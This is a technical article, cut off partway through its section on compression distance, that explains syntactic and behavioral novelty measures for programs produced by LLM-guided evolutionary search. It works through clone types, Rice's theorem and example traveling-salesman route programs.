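# Behavioral and syntactic measures of novelty for generated programs

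## Archives of generated programs and the novelty score

A novelty measure for programs scores how different a new program is from a collection of older ones. Researchers who use large language models to search for better programs depend on such measures because a model asked a thousand times to improve a program can easily return much the same one many times. Syntactic measures compare the programs' code without running it, while behavioral measures compare what the programs do when they run. The two kinds can give opposite results for the same pair of programs, so the choice of measure affects which programs a search keeps.

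### How a language model searches for programs

The method suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to score. A common test problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program, the evaluator, can check any proposed arrangement and add up the radii.

*GAE* (2026) describes the search loop of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that several research groups have built on. The search stores programs it has produced and evaluated in an archive. In each round, the system draws a parent program and some high-scoring examples from the archive and puts their code in a prompt. The language model returns a changed version of the parent, either as a list of search-and-replace edits or as a full rewrite. The system runs the new program, the evaluator scores it, and the program joins the archive if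 it qualifies.

Many systems of this type keep the model frozen throughout the search. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frozen model can reuse earlier solutions only through its prompt. Anything the search has gained by round 500 is therefore in the archive, and the model reads a few programs from it at a time.

### What near-copies cost

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard, and they published timings. The model needed about 30 seconds to propose a change. A quick first test took 60 to 90 seconds, and a fuller second test took another 300 to 450. Only about 12% of the proposals passed the first test, which kept the average cost down. A near-copy of an archived program is unlikely to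 drop out that early: its original passed both tests, so the copy will usually pass the first one too. The search then spends somewhere between six and a half and nine and a half minutes on a score it more or less already had. (For scale, one of their runs, with 1,500 iterations, took about three weeks.)

Such copies are probably common. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *TurboEvolve* that repeated calls to the model with similar parents and examples can return nearly the same rewrite, because each call has no record of what the others produced.

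Copies arguably do more harm by filling the archive than by wasting time. Suppose a search on the circle problem has found a grid layout that scores 2.50, and the archive keeps the ten best programs. Slight variations of the grid soon fill all ten places. A program that arranges the circles in a spiral and scores 2.30 at its first attempt is rejected, even if a few rounds of tuning would have raised its score above the grid's. From then on, every parent and every example is a grid, so nothing in the prompts would lead the model toward a different layout.

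Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, regard program search as especially prone to this and call its landscape "highly deceptive". A search that moves only to higher-scoring programs can end at one that no small change improves, while better programs exist further away.

### Novelty search and its formula

The idea of scoring novelty directly is older than language models that write code. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots. In one task a robot had to reach a goal in a maze, and the obvious score was how close to the goal it ended up. Some dead ends in the maze lay close to the goal, so robots in those dead ends scored well, and any robot on the way to the real solution had to score worse first. Lehman and Stanley's proposal was radical. They dropped the objective and rewarded a robot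 only for behaving differently from earlier robots, on the bet that unusual behavior would supply the intermediate steps that the objective failed to reward. (In their maze and walking tasks the bet paid off.)

Their novelty score for an individual $x$ is the mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$ in the combined current population and archive. The experimenter picks the fixed number $k$ by trial and fits the difference measure $\mathrm{dist}$ to the task. An individual whose score exceeds a threshold $\rho_{\min}$ enters the archive permanently.

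In this example, $k = 3$, the threshold is 0.40, and distances range from 0 for identical programs to 1. There are six older programs to compare against.

| New program | Distances to the six, sorted | Mean of all six | Novelty score ($k=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.53 | (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.53 | (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.50 |

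Of the two programs, only B enters the archive. Averaging over all six would have given them equal scores, even though A has three close neighbors and B has none. The formula therefore uses only the nearest neighbors.

A larger $k$ can let duplicates into the archive. For example, an exact copy of an isolated program might have distances of 0, 0.70 and 0.70 to its three nearest neighbors. With $k = 3$ its score is 0.47, so it would enter the archive, but with $k = 1$ its score would be 0. A rule for catching duplicates therefore works better if it uses only the distance to the nearest program.

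Lehman and Stanley's $\mathrm{dist}$ compares behaviors. If a walking robot's behavior is defined as the place where it ends up, all networks that bring it to the same place count as one, which keeps the number of possible new behaviors manageable. They also warned that methods for keeping a population diverse may fail if differences between genomes do not correspond to differences in behavior. In a search over programs, the genome is the code. Several systems that now search with language models keep an archive of different solutions but compare their code instead of their behavior.

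### Where a distance enters the search

A novelty filter uses a distance to compare a new program with those in the archive before the system runs it. If the program is too similar to an archived one, the filter rejects it, so the system does not have to evaluate it. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses a filter that compares numerical summaries of the code and refers close cases to a language model.

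Another use is to sort programs into niches, so that a program competes only with others of its own sort. The standard method is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. The user picks a few features, cuts the range of each into intervals, and so gets a grid of cells, each with room for one program. Kumar and colleagues apply it to Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer, and their two features are how many processes a program starts and how much memory it covers. One step of the method goes like this:

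1. Draw a program at random from the grid.
2. Have the language model change it.
3. Run the result to get its score and its cell.
4. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or if its score beats the occupant's.

An archive's grid acts as a coarse distance that treats two programs as the same if they share a cell and as different otherwise. On the circle problem, the spiral layout at 2.30 would survive alongside the grid layout at 2.50 as long as the chosen features put them in different cells.

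Islands serve a similar purpose on a larger scale. An island is a sub-population that develops separately from the others, apart from occasional migration. Migration spreads good ideas, but too much of it tends to lower overall diversity (*CodeEvolve*, 2025). Many systems start every island from the same program. When Yang and colleagues have a pool of programs from earlier runs, they instead group those programs by code similarity and give each island one group. They then let a limited number of programs move between groups.

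Distances also affect which programs become parents. They do so directly in Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, where the individuals with the highest novelty scores reproduce, and indirectly when programs are stored in a grid. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), an attempt to find new one-to-one correspondences in mathematics with OpenEvolve, drew parents at random from the grid, which gives an odd program alone in its cell the same chance as the best one. OpenEvolve can also add diverse programs to the examples in the prompt, and a configuration in its documentation includes three top programs and two diverse ones. One of the selection rules that Lange and colleagues offer spreads the search by counting offspring instead of measuring distance. It favors parents that score well and have had few offspring.

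Finally, a distance can be part of the reward that trains the model. The model in *EVE* (2026) writes image-editing programs and gets a higher reward when their texts overlap less, as measured by BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. A poor reward has wider effects than a poor filter or grid, which spoils only one archive, because it changes how the model writes programs, including those for later problems.

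### The two default axes of OpenEvolve

OpenEvolve's default grid defines cells by code alone, using two axes that *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lists as code length and diversity for version 0.3.2. In the code of OpenEvolve (2026), the first axis is named "complexity" and bins programs by their number of characters.

OpenEvolve calculates the second by comparing a new program with a reference set of others. Each comparison uses only the differences in the number of characters, the number of line breaks, and the set of characters that occur. This is much cruder than the documentation's term, "structural diversity", which suggests a comparison of how programs are built.

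If two programs are identical except that one ends in `return a - b` and the other in `return b - a`, they have the same length, line breaks and characters. The measured difference between them is therefore zero, although their answers have opposite signs whenever `a` and `b` differ. Adding a twenty-line comment to one of them produces a large difference from the original, although the program still does exactly the same thing.

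Both errors have consequences in the grid. The commented copy is longer and more "diverse", so it may land in an empty cell, and an empty cell admits any program that reaches it. The copy then sits in the archive and can become a parent. It also improves the usual summary of how well such an archive is doing. *GAE* defines this summary, the QD-score (for quality and diversity), as

$$\mathrm{QD}(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_{c\,:\,\mathcal{A}[c] \neq \emptyset} f(\mathcal{A}[c])$$

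that is, the sum of the scores $f$ of the programs in all occupied cells $c$ of the archive $\mathcal{A}$. If a copy of a program that scores 2.50 takes an empty cell, the QD-score goes up by 2.50, although the search has found nothing. The opposite error hits the spiral program from the circle example. If its length and its characters happen to resemble those of the grid program, the two fall into the same cell, and the spiral loses with 2.30 against 2.50.

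This axis confuses even some users. Poudel and colleagues, who worked with version 0.5.1, describe it as a distance between vectors that a model computes from the code, which would be a different measure with different errors. OpenEvolve's documentation mentions such vectors in connection with an optional novelty filter, so either the researchers' setup differed from the default or their description is mistaken.

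Users can replace OpenEvolve's default axes with any number that the evaluator returns, such as memory use, and the experiments in *AgenticEvolve* replaced both defaults with features of the task. *LoongFlow* (2025) also describes a grid with code-based cells. Its example features are code length and cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through the code), and it presents the grid as a way to ensure "behavioral diversity", although neither feature depends on what a program outputs.

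### What there is to compare

Counting characters takes less computation than almost any other way of comparing programs, but comparing their syntax trees or code embeddings works better. A syntax tree is the nested structure of statements and expressions that a parser extracts from code, leaving out spacing and ordinary comments. A code embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a piece of code, with the aim of giving similar pieces similar lists. A system can also compare how two programs behave, using their outputs on the same inputs or their execution traces, which record the steps each program takes and the values of its variables as it runs.

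The choice of distance measure greatly affects how many programs count as distinct. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports on 233 variants of an agent harness, the code around a language model that lets it act as an agent. The analysis merged variants whose distance was within 0.001 of zero. This left 209 groups when the code was compared token by token, 214 when it was compared line by line, and 70 when syntax trees were compared. With a tolerance of 0.01, the counts fell to 102, 96 and 27, respectively. Most of the gap comes from rewording, which token and line distances count as difference and the tree distance largely ignores. None of these counts shows how many different behaviors the variants have, since none of the three distances involves running the code.

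A language model can raise a novelty score with a new idea, but it can often do so much more easily by renaming variables, splitting a line or adding a comment. Which of these changes raises the score depends on the distance used to compare programs. Evaluating a measure therefore requires knowing how much mere rewording can raise the score and which real differences it scores at or near zero.

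## When two programs count as the same

A change is mere rewording if it leaves the program the same, but "the same" can mean that two programs match in their text, in the steps they take, or only in the answers they return. A novelty measure that is right by one of these standards can be wrong by another.

### Six levels of sameness

The levels below run from strict to loose. The last column gives the closest of the four clone types that software engineers use to classify duplicated code.

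| Level | Two programs are the same if they... | Closest clone type |
|---|---|---|
| Text | have the same characters, apart from spacing and comments | Type 1 |
| Renaming | differ only in the names they give to their own variables | Type 2 |
| Structure | nest the same kinds of statements in the same way, with few exceptions | Type 3 |
| Procedure | take the same steps on every input | none |
| Output | return the same output on every input | Type 4 |
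| Score | get the same number from the evaluator | none |

Clone types come from software maintenance, where a programmer who fixes a bug in one piece of code has to find its copies and fix them too. Types 1 and 2 are well defined, but Types 3 and 4 are fuzzy, according to *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020). Researchers disagree about how much code two Type 3 clones must share, and about how closely two Type 4 clones must match in function.

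Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) explain in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* that competing definitions add to the confusion. Carter and colleagues (1993) required only that a Type 4 clone do the same job as the original, while Roy and colleagues (2009) also required different syntax. But the usual definitions of Type 3 don't limit how many statements a programmer may add or remove, so it is unclear where Type 3 ends and Type 4 begins.

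Programs that have the same text, or differ only in the names they use, also match at every level further down the table. Matching structure doesn't guarantee this. For example, replacing a function that finds the smallest item with one that finds the largest changes the output but not the structure.

The usual definition of Type 2 has a similar gap because it ignores names and literal values. It counts the two programs from the previous section that end in `return a - b` and `return b - a` as clones. Ignoring literal values is also risky in a program search, where the goal may be to find a better constant. "Renaming" here therefore means only that each variable gets one new name wherever it occurs, while literal values and library functions stay the same.

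### Equal outputs from different algorithms

Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and moves each to its place among those it has already sorted. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. The table shows the steps of both on the same list.

| | Insertion sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| After round 1 | 3 4 2 1 | 3 2 1 4 |
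| After round 2 | 2 3 4 1 | 2 1 3 4 |
| After round 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Bubble sort and insertion sort return the same output for every list of numbers, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart. Zhang and Lu (2026) use this pair in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* to argue that a similarity measure should account for how an algorithm reaches its answer. The steps matter when someone wants to stop the program early or extend it. After one round, bubble sort has put the largest item in its final place, which helps someone who needs only the top few. Insertion sort can start before the whole list has arrived.

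Even this difference depends on how one describes the algorithms. A sorting network is a fixed circuit of elements that each compare two items and swap them if they are out of order. Elements that handle different items can work at the same time. Insertion sort and bubble sort are identical when described as sorting networks.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places algorithms in a layer between programs and functions. Many programs can express the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Some rewrites clearly leave the algorithm unchanged, such as swapping the order of two unrelated jobs, moving the last pass of a loop outside it, or splitting a loop that does two unrelated jobs into two loops. Any general rule for sameness must fall between treating every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs that compute the same function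 as one algorithm. Yanofsky concedes that the choice between these extremes is subjective.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition can capture the intuitive notion of two algorithms being the same. One of their examples is a way to put exam papers in alphabetical order. With 40 papers, the grader makes eight stacks of five, sorts each stack by insertion, and then merges stacks in pairs until one is left. This method is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if one stack holds all 40. A slight change in stack size doesn't seem to change the algorithm, yet a series of such changes leads from mergesort to insertion sort. If sameness were transitive, mergesort and insertion sort would therefore have to be the same algorithm, and hardly anyone thinks they are.

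A distance handles this better than a yes-or-no answer because it can place neighbors in the chain 0.05 apart and the two ends 0.80 apart. The problem returns when a novelty filter needs a threshold, since any threshold will separate some programs that are nearly alike, but the user can see the threshold and change it.

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, also work with degrees of difference. Their benchmark contains 7,623 pairs of human solutions to programming problems, chosen with the help of language models that judged whether the two solutions used different algorithms. Another round of labeling then graded each pair:

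| Grade | What differs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | the general approach, such as simulation or bitmasking | 3,276 |
| Medium | the technique within one approach | 2,000 |
| Weak | only the data structure | 1,672 |
| Identical | none of these | 675 |

The labels showed no difference for about 9% of the pairs that had passed as different. In a trial on 100 random pairs, the judgments of six commercial models predicted one another fairly well, and Jangra and Muresan attributed the remaining disagreement to the models' different thresholds.

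### Who needs which level

Whether two programs count as the same depends more on purpose than on personal taste, according to Blass and colleagues. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor has one version that divides and another that repeatedly subtracts. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm" because they care about the idea. Someone running the algorithm on a processor that cannot divide needs to tell the two versions apart.

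Another example is a program P that takes its input from a program Q. One way to combine them is to run Q once and store all its output, which is fast but can take a lot of memory. Another is to rerun Q whenever P needs another character, which takes little memory but far more time. Both combinations produce the same output, so they are interchangeable unless time or memory is tight.

In a program search, different parts of the system need different levels:

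- To avoid evaluating a program twice, the renaming level is enough. Two programs that differ only in variable names will get the same score, so the system can reuse the old one.
- To replace a function inside working software, an engineer needs equal outputs on every input the software can produce, and usually similar speed.
- To keep an archive varied, the procedure level is probably the most useful. The language model reads archived code for ideas, and two routes to the same answer can lead to different improvements. (Insertion sort, for instance, is one step in the chain that leads to mergesort.)
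- To rank finished programs, the score is all that counts.

Equal scores are too loose a standard for treating two programs as the same in an archive, though they are still useful. In Zhang and Lu's search system, programs with exactly equal scores share a cluster within their island. An exact tie is a fair hint that two programs return the same thing when scores have many decimal places, but quite different programs often tie when scores are whole numbers.

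### Why no program can decide whether outputs are equal

Sameness at the output level is easy to define, but no general method can check whether two programs have it. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

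For equality of outputs, the proof is short. Suppose someone had written a function `same(p, q)` that always finished and correctly answered whether `p` and `q` return the same output on every input. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write these two functions:

```python
def p(n):
    a(i)
    return 0

def q(n):
    return 0
```

If `a` eventually stops on input `i`, then `p` returns 0 for every `n`, as `q` does, and `same(p, q)` returns yes. If `a` runs forever on `i`, then `p` never returns, and `same(p, q)` returns no. So `same` could determine whether any given program stops on any given input, which is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it, so `same` cannot exist.

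The theorem still allows proofs about particular pairs, and people often prove that two short programs are equivalent. But it rules out a perfect standard form. If a procedure always finished and gave two programs the same form exactly when their outputs agreed on every input, we could implement `same` by comparing the two forms.

Endless loops are a minor problem in practice because evaluators stop slow programs (after 50 seconds in Zhang and Lu's experiments). The harder problem is that most tasks have too many possible inputs to try them all, so every behavioral measure is an approximation from finitely many runs. A single input on which the outputs differ proves that two programs differ, but programs that agree on a thousand inputs may still differ on the next one. The number of inputs needed depends on how rarely the programs disagree.

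### False novelty and missed novelty

A novelty measure can make two kinds of error: *false novelty*, a high distance between programs that don't differ in any way that matters for the task, and *missed novelty*, a low distance between programs that do.

Zhang and Lu found a good candidate for false novelty among 30 programs they examined from one of their searches. The task was the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Two of the programs had quite different code, and CodeBLEU, a measure that combines text and structure, placed them far apart, but both always went to the nearest unvisited city. One was supposed to consider future moves as well, but a bug set all the values for those moves to zero. The other gave distance so much weight that its remaining terms never affected the choice.

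Bad training data can cause a measure to miss novelty. Many researchers have trained and tested detectors of Type 4 clones on BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java methods. Its human judges marked single methods that performed some function, such as copying a file, even if this was a small part of what the method did. Any two methods with the same mark then became a "true" clone pair, although the judges were never asked whether the two were similar. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined a sample of 406 pairs from the part of the dataset where the code is least similar, and estimated that 93.9% of the pairs there are not functionally similar. The mislabeling may affect results in 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed. A measure trained on those labels would learn to give low distances to programs that do different jobs.

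A good measure has to meet two demands:

1. It stays near zero under behavior-preserving rewrites, meaning changes to the code that leave the output the same on every input.
2. It is clearly above zero for real differences.

Either demand is trivial to meet alone. A distance that is always 0 satisfies the first, and a distance of 1 between any two non-identical texts satisfies the second. The demands can also conflict. Replacing insertion sort with bubble sort preserves behavior but changes the procedure, so a user who cares about procedure should apply the first demand only to rewrites that preserve both, such as renaming.

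A novelty filter that lets a near-copy through wastes one evaluation and perhaps a place in the archive, while a filter that rejects a program that really is new discards it before it is scored. When evaluation takes little compute, it therefore makes sense to let many near-copies through.

### The seven route programs

Seven short programs for the traveling salesman problem show what the two demands mean in practice. Each takes a start city and a table `d` of distances, and returns an order in which to visit the cities. The score is the length of the round trip, including the way back to the start, and lower is better. The *base* program always goes to the nearest unvisited city:

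```python
import numpy as np

def route(start, d):
    path = [start]
    left = [c for c in range(len(d)) if c != start]
    while left:
        i = np.argmin([d[path[-1]][c] for c in left])
        path.append(left.pop(i))
    return path
```

Here `path[-1]` is the current city, `left` holds the cities still to visit, and `np.argmin` returns the position of the smallest number in a list.

The *renamed* program has new names for everything except the function itself, which the evaluator has to be able to call:

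```python
def route(origin, dist):
    tour = [origin]
    todo = [k for k in range(len(dist)) if k != origin]
    while todo:
        j = np.argmin([dist[tour[-1]][k] for k in todo])
        tour.append(todo.pop(j))
    return tour
```

The *padded* program also adds up the distance traveled so far, but the total has no effect on the route:

```python
def route(start, d):
    path = [start]
    total = 0
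    left = [c for c in range(len(d)) if c != start]
    while left:
        i = np.argmin([d[path[-1]][c] for c in left])
        total = total + d[path[-1]][left[i]]
        path.append(left.pop(i))
    return path
```

In the *restructured* program, an explicit loop replaces `argmin`:

```python
def route(start, d):
    path = [start]
    left = [c for c in range(len(d)) if c != start]
    while left:
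        best = 0
        for i in range(1, len(left)):
            if d[path[-1]][left[i]] < d[path[-1]][left[best]]:
                best = i
        path.append(left.pop(best))
    return path
```

The remaining three programs each differ from the base in a single line.

| Program | Change to the base | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Farthest* | `np.argmax` replaces `np.argmin` | goes to the farthest unvisited city |
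| *Outward* | `d[start][c]` replaces `d[path[-1]][c]` | visits cities in order of distance from the start |
| *Tail-swapped* | `path[-2:] = [path[-1], path[-2]]` comes before `return path` | exchanges the last two cities of the base route |

Two small instances are enough to tell the different routes apart. In both, the cities lie on a line and the trip starts at 0. Instance 1 has cities at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and instance 2 has cities at -2, 0, 1 and 3.

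| Program | Route on instance 1 | Length | Route on instance 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, renamed, padded, restructured | 0, 1, 3, 7 | 14 | 0, 1, 3, -2 | 10 |
| Outward | 0, 1, 3, 7 | 14 | 0, 1, -2, 3 | 12 |
| Tail-swapped | 0, 1, 7, 3 | 14 | 0, 1, -2, 3 | 12 |
| Farthest | 0, 7, 1, 3 | 18 | 0, 3, -2, 1 | 12 |

Base and outward choose different cities after the first move on instance 2. From 1, the nearest unvisited city is 3, but -2 is closer to the start. These two programs would look identical if tested only on instance 1, as would outward and tail-swapped if tested only on instance 2. Scores are even less informative than routes, since outward and tail-swapped get the same score on both instances although their routes on instance 1 differ.

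Neither instance can reveal a change from `<` to `<=` in the restructured program. With `<=`, the program would keep the last of several equally near cities instead of the first, which is the one `argmin` keeps. The difference shows up only when there is a tie, for example with cities at -1, 0 and 1 and a start at 0.

### What a good measure should report for each pair

Seven programs make 21 pairs. Six of these are pairs among base, renamed, padded and restructured, and a good measure should put all six near zero. It should also give these four programs the same distance to any one of the other three, so that renamed is as far from farthest as base is. The distances from base to farthest, outward and tail-swapped then determine all 12 pairs between the two groups. The last three pairs are those among farthest, outward and tail-swapped.

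| Pair | Distance a good measure should give | Where purpose matters |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of base, renamed, padded, restructured | near zero | if speed counts |
| Base and farthest | clearly above zero | hardly anywhere |
| Base and outward | clearly above zero | if all cities lie on one side of the start |
| Base and tail-swapped | above zero, but small | almost everywhere |
| Farthest and outward | clearly above zero | if direction of travel is irrelevant |
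| Farthest and tail-swapped | clearly above zero | if direction of travel is irrelevant |
| Outward and tail-swapped | clearly above zero | if only scores count |

The restructured program takes exactly the same steps as the base program if a step means choosing a city. If a step means executing a line of code, the restructured program takes many more, and it would also be slower on a large map. Choosing a city is the sensible unit in a search for better routes.

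Base and outward are the same program for a courier whose depot stands at the end of a straight road, with every customer further along it. The nearest unvisited customer is then always the next one out from the depot, so the two programs always choose the same route. A search should still keep both, because they follow different rules.

Farthest follows a different rule from the other programs, but on instance 2 it produces the same round trip as outward and tail-swapped, in reverse. If only the length of the trip matters, a comparison of outputs should probably treat a route and its reverse as equal. Blass and colleagues raise a similar question about two programs that sort the same numbers, one in increasing order and one in decreasing order. The two can be seen as one algorithm that formats its output in two ways.

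Tail-swapped is the hardest case. It builds the whole base route and then exchanges two cities, so its procedure is nearly the same as the base's, but with three or more cities its output always differs. Zhang and Lu's benchmark of 30 program pairs excludes this combination of similar behavior and different outputs because they considered it infeasible. That holds if "similar" means identical, but a single added exchange is enough to produce a counterexample. Someone driving the route on instance 2 would notice the difference, since the trip is 2 longer. For an archive of ideas, a blind exchange at the end adds very little. However, one more edit could make the program exchange two cities only when this shortens the trip, which would be the beginning of local search, a different way of solving the problem. A small positive distance between base and tail-swapped therefore seems right, well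 below the distance between base and farthest.

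## Distances between texts and syntax trees

A computer can count many of the differences among the seven route programs without running them. The simplest counts compare the programs as sequences of tokens, which are the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as a name, a bracket or an operator. Others compare their syntax trees.

### Edit distance on tokens

The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For sequences $a_1 \dots a_m$ and $b_1 \dots b_n$, the standard method fills in a table. Its entry $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ tokens of one and the first $j$ tokens of the other:

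$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{delete } a_i \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert } b_j \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{pair the two} \end{cases}$$

The bracket is 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they are equal. The edges of the table are $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$, since only deletions or insertions lead to or from an empty sequence. For `return a - b` and `return b - a`, the table looks like this:

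| | (empty) | `return` | `b` | `-` | `a` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `return` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `a` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `-` | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `b` | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The distance is the entry at the bottom right, 2. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a normalized distance of 2/4 = 0.50. (OpenEvolve's default diversity axis puts this pair at zero.)

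From `def` onward, the base route program has 72 tokens. These are its distances to the other six:

| Program | Edits | Tokens in the longer program | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 21 | 72 | 0.29 |
| Padded | 21 | 93 | 0.23 |
| Restructured | 37 | 98 | 0.38 |
| Farthest | 1 | 72 | 0.01 |
| Outward | 5 | 72 | 0.07 |
| Tail-swapped | 20 | 92 | 0.22 |

A good measure would rank these programs in nearly the reverse order. All three programs that return the same routes as the base are further from it than any of the three that return different routes. A novelty filter with a threshold of 0.10 would admit the three copies and reject the programs `farthest` and `outward`. No other threshold would work, because any that admits `farthest` also admits the three copies.

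The time needed to fill in the table is proportional to the number of entries, which is the product of the two lengths, or about 5,000 for two programs of this size. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), which documents a package for similarity search, reports about 200,000 distances per second on its sample data. Even if each distance took a thousand times as long to compute for long programs, comparing a new program with 1,000 archived ones would take five seconds. The evaluations that Poudel and colleagues timed took over six minutes.

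### What padding adds

Suppose a program has $n$ tokens and a copy of it has $k$ extra ones that do nothing. Deleting them takes $k$ edits, and no shorter way exists, because each edit changes the length by at most one. The longer program has $n + k$ tokens, so

$$\text{distance} = \frac{k}{n+k}$$

Adding 60 tokens of padding to a 60-token program gives a distance of 60/120 = 0.50, and adding 540 gives 540/600 = 0.90. Renaming can change only the tokens that are names, so if 24 of the 60 tokens are names, renaming them all gives 24/60 = 0.40. Swapping `argmin` for `argmax` in a 60-token program gives 1/60, or about 0.02.

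Solving the formula for $k$ shows how much padding a copy needs to pass a filter with threshold $t$:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}\,n$$

At a threshold of 0.10, a copy of a program can enter the archive if it is padded with useless tokens equal to about a ninth of the program's length. For a 60-token program that is seven tokens, so three lines such as `x = 0` are enough. The same program can enter repeatedly because padded copies can also be far from each other. For example, two copies of a 60-token program are 0.50 apart if each ends in 60 useless tokens that differ from the other's.

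What padding adds depends on the denominator, and some systems divide by something other than the longer length:

| Measure | Distance to a padded copy | $n=60$, $k=60$ | $n=60$, $k=540$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits divided by the longer length | $k/(n+k)$ | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Edits divided by the sum of the lengths | $k/(2n+k)$ | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Edits divided by the shorter length | $k/n$ | 1.00 | 9.00 |
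| Edits, not divided | $k$ | 60 | 540 |
| 1 minus the matched share of the shorter program | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing edits by the shorter length, or not dividing at all, leaves the distance with no upper limit, so a single bloated program can look more novel than everything else in the archive. The last row also uses the shorter length, but it counts matching tokens instead of edits. A padded copy contains the whole original, so its distance to the original is zero. But tail-swapped also contains the whole base program, as does any real improvement that only adds code, so an archive that rejects every such program would lose many good ideas.

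Normalization can also hide differences. If the same 540 tokens of code, such as a routine that loads the map, are added to both base and farthest, the distance between them falls from 1/72 to 1/612. When the model rewrites only one small function of a long file during a search, it therefore makes sense to compare only that function.

Dividing by the longer length has another drawback, mainly for large archives: the resulting distance can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, the sequences `a b` and `b a` are 2/2 = 1 apart, but each is only 1/3 from `a b a`. Fast search methods use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons. If a new program is 0.80 from X, and Y is 0.10 from X, the new program must be at least 0.70 from Y. Violations are rare when lengths vary little, according to the library manual, but padding makes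 lengths vary. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) proves that the rule holds if the denominator is instead the number of steps in the edit path, including steps that leave a token unchanged. Turning `a b` into `b a` by deleting `a`, keeping `b` and inserting `a` takes two edits in three steps, so the distance is 2/3, the same as the detour through `a b a`. This denominator doesn't help against padding, which still gives a distance of $k/(n+k)$.

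### Counting shared fragments

Another family of measures checks how many short fragments two programs share. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. BLEU, the score from machine translation, compares a candidate text with a reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, counting each at most as often as it occurs there. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

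The brevity penalty BP is $e^{1-r/c}$ if the candidate's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$, and 1 otherwise. Subtracting BLEU from 1 gives a distance.

| Compared with the base | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | 1 − BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 51/72 | 30/71 | 16/70 | 8/69 | 0.70 |
| Farthest | 71/72 | 69/71 | 67/70 | 65/69 | 0.04 |

Changing one token breaks up to four 4-grams, and names appear throughout a program, so only eight of the 69 4-grams survive the renaming. The distance is therefore 0.70, compared with an edit distance of 0.29. Padding also raises the distance, by an amount that depends on which program is the reference. If a 60-token original is padded with 60 tokens that share no fragments with it, the distance is about 0.50 with the padded copy as the candidate and about 0.63 with the original as the candidate.

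Python programs share fragments such as `in range(len(`, which makes unrelated programs look alike. CrystalBLEU drops the most common n-grams of a language before computing BLEU. This improves comparisons between unrelated programs, but it probably makes renaming look even more novel. The eight 4-grams that survive renaming come from `in range(len(`, `= np.argmin([` and `[-1]][`, and at least some of these are the kind of boilerplate that CrystalBLEU drops.

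Compression offers a way to find shared fragments of any length. If $C(x)$ is the size of program $x$ after compression and $xy$ is the two programs joined together, the normalized compression distance is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x),\, C(y))}{\max(C(x),\, C(y))}$$

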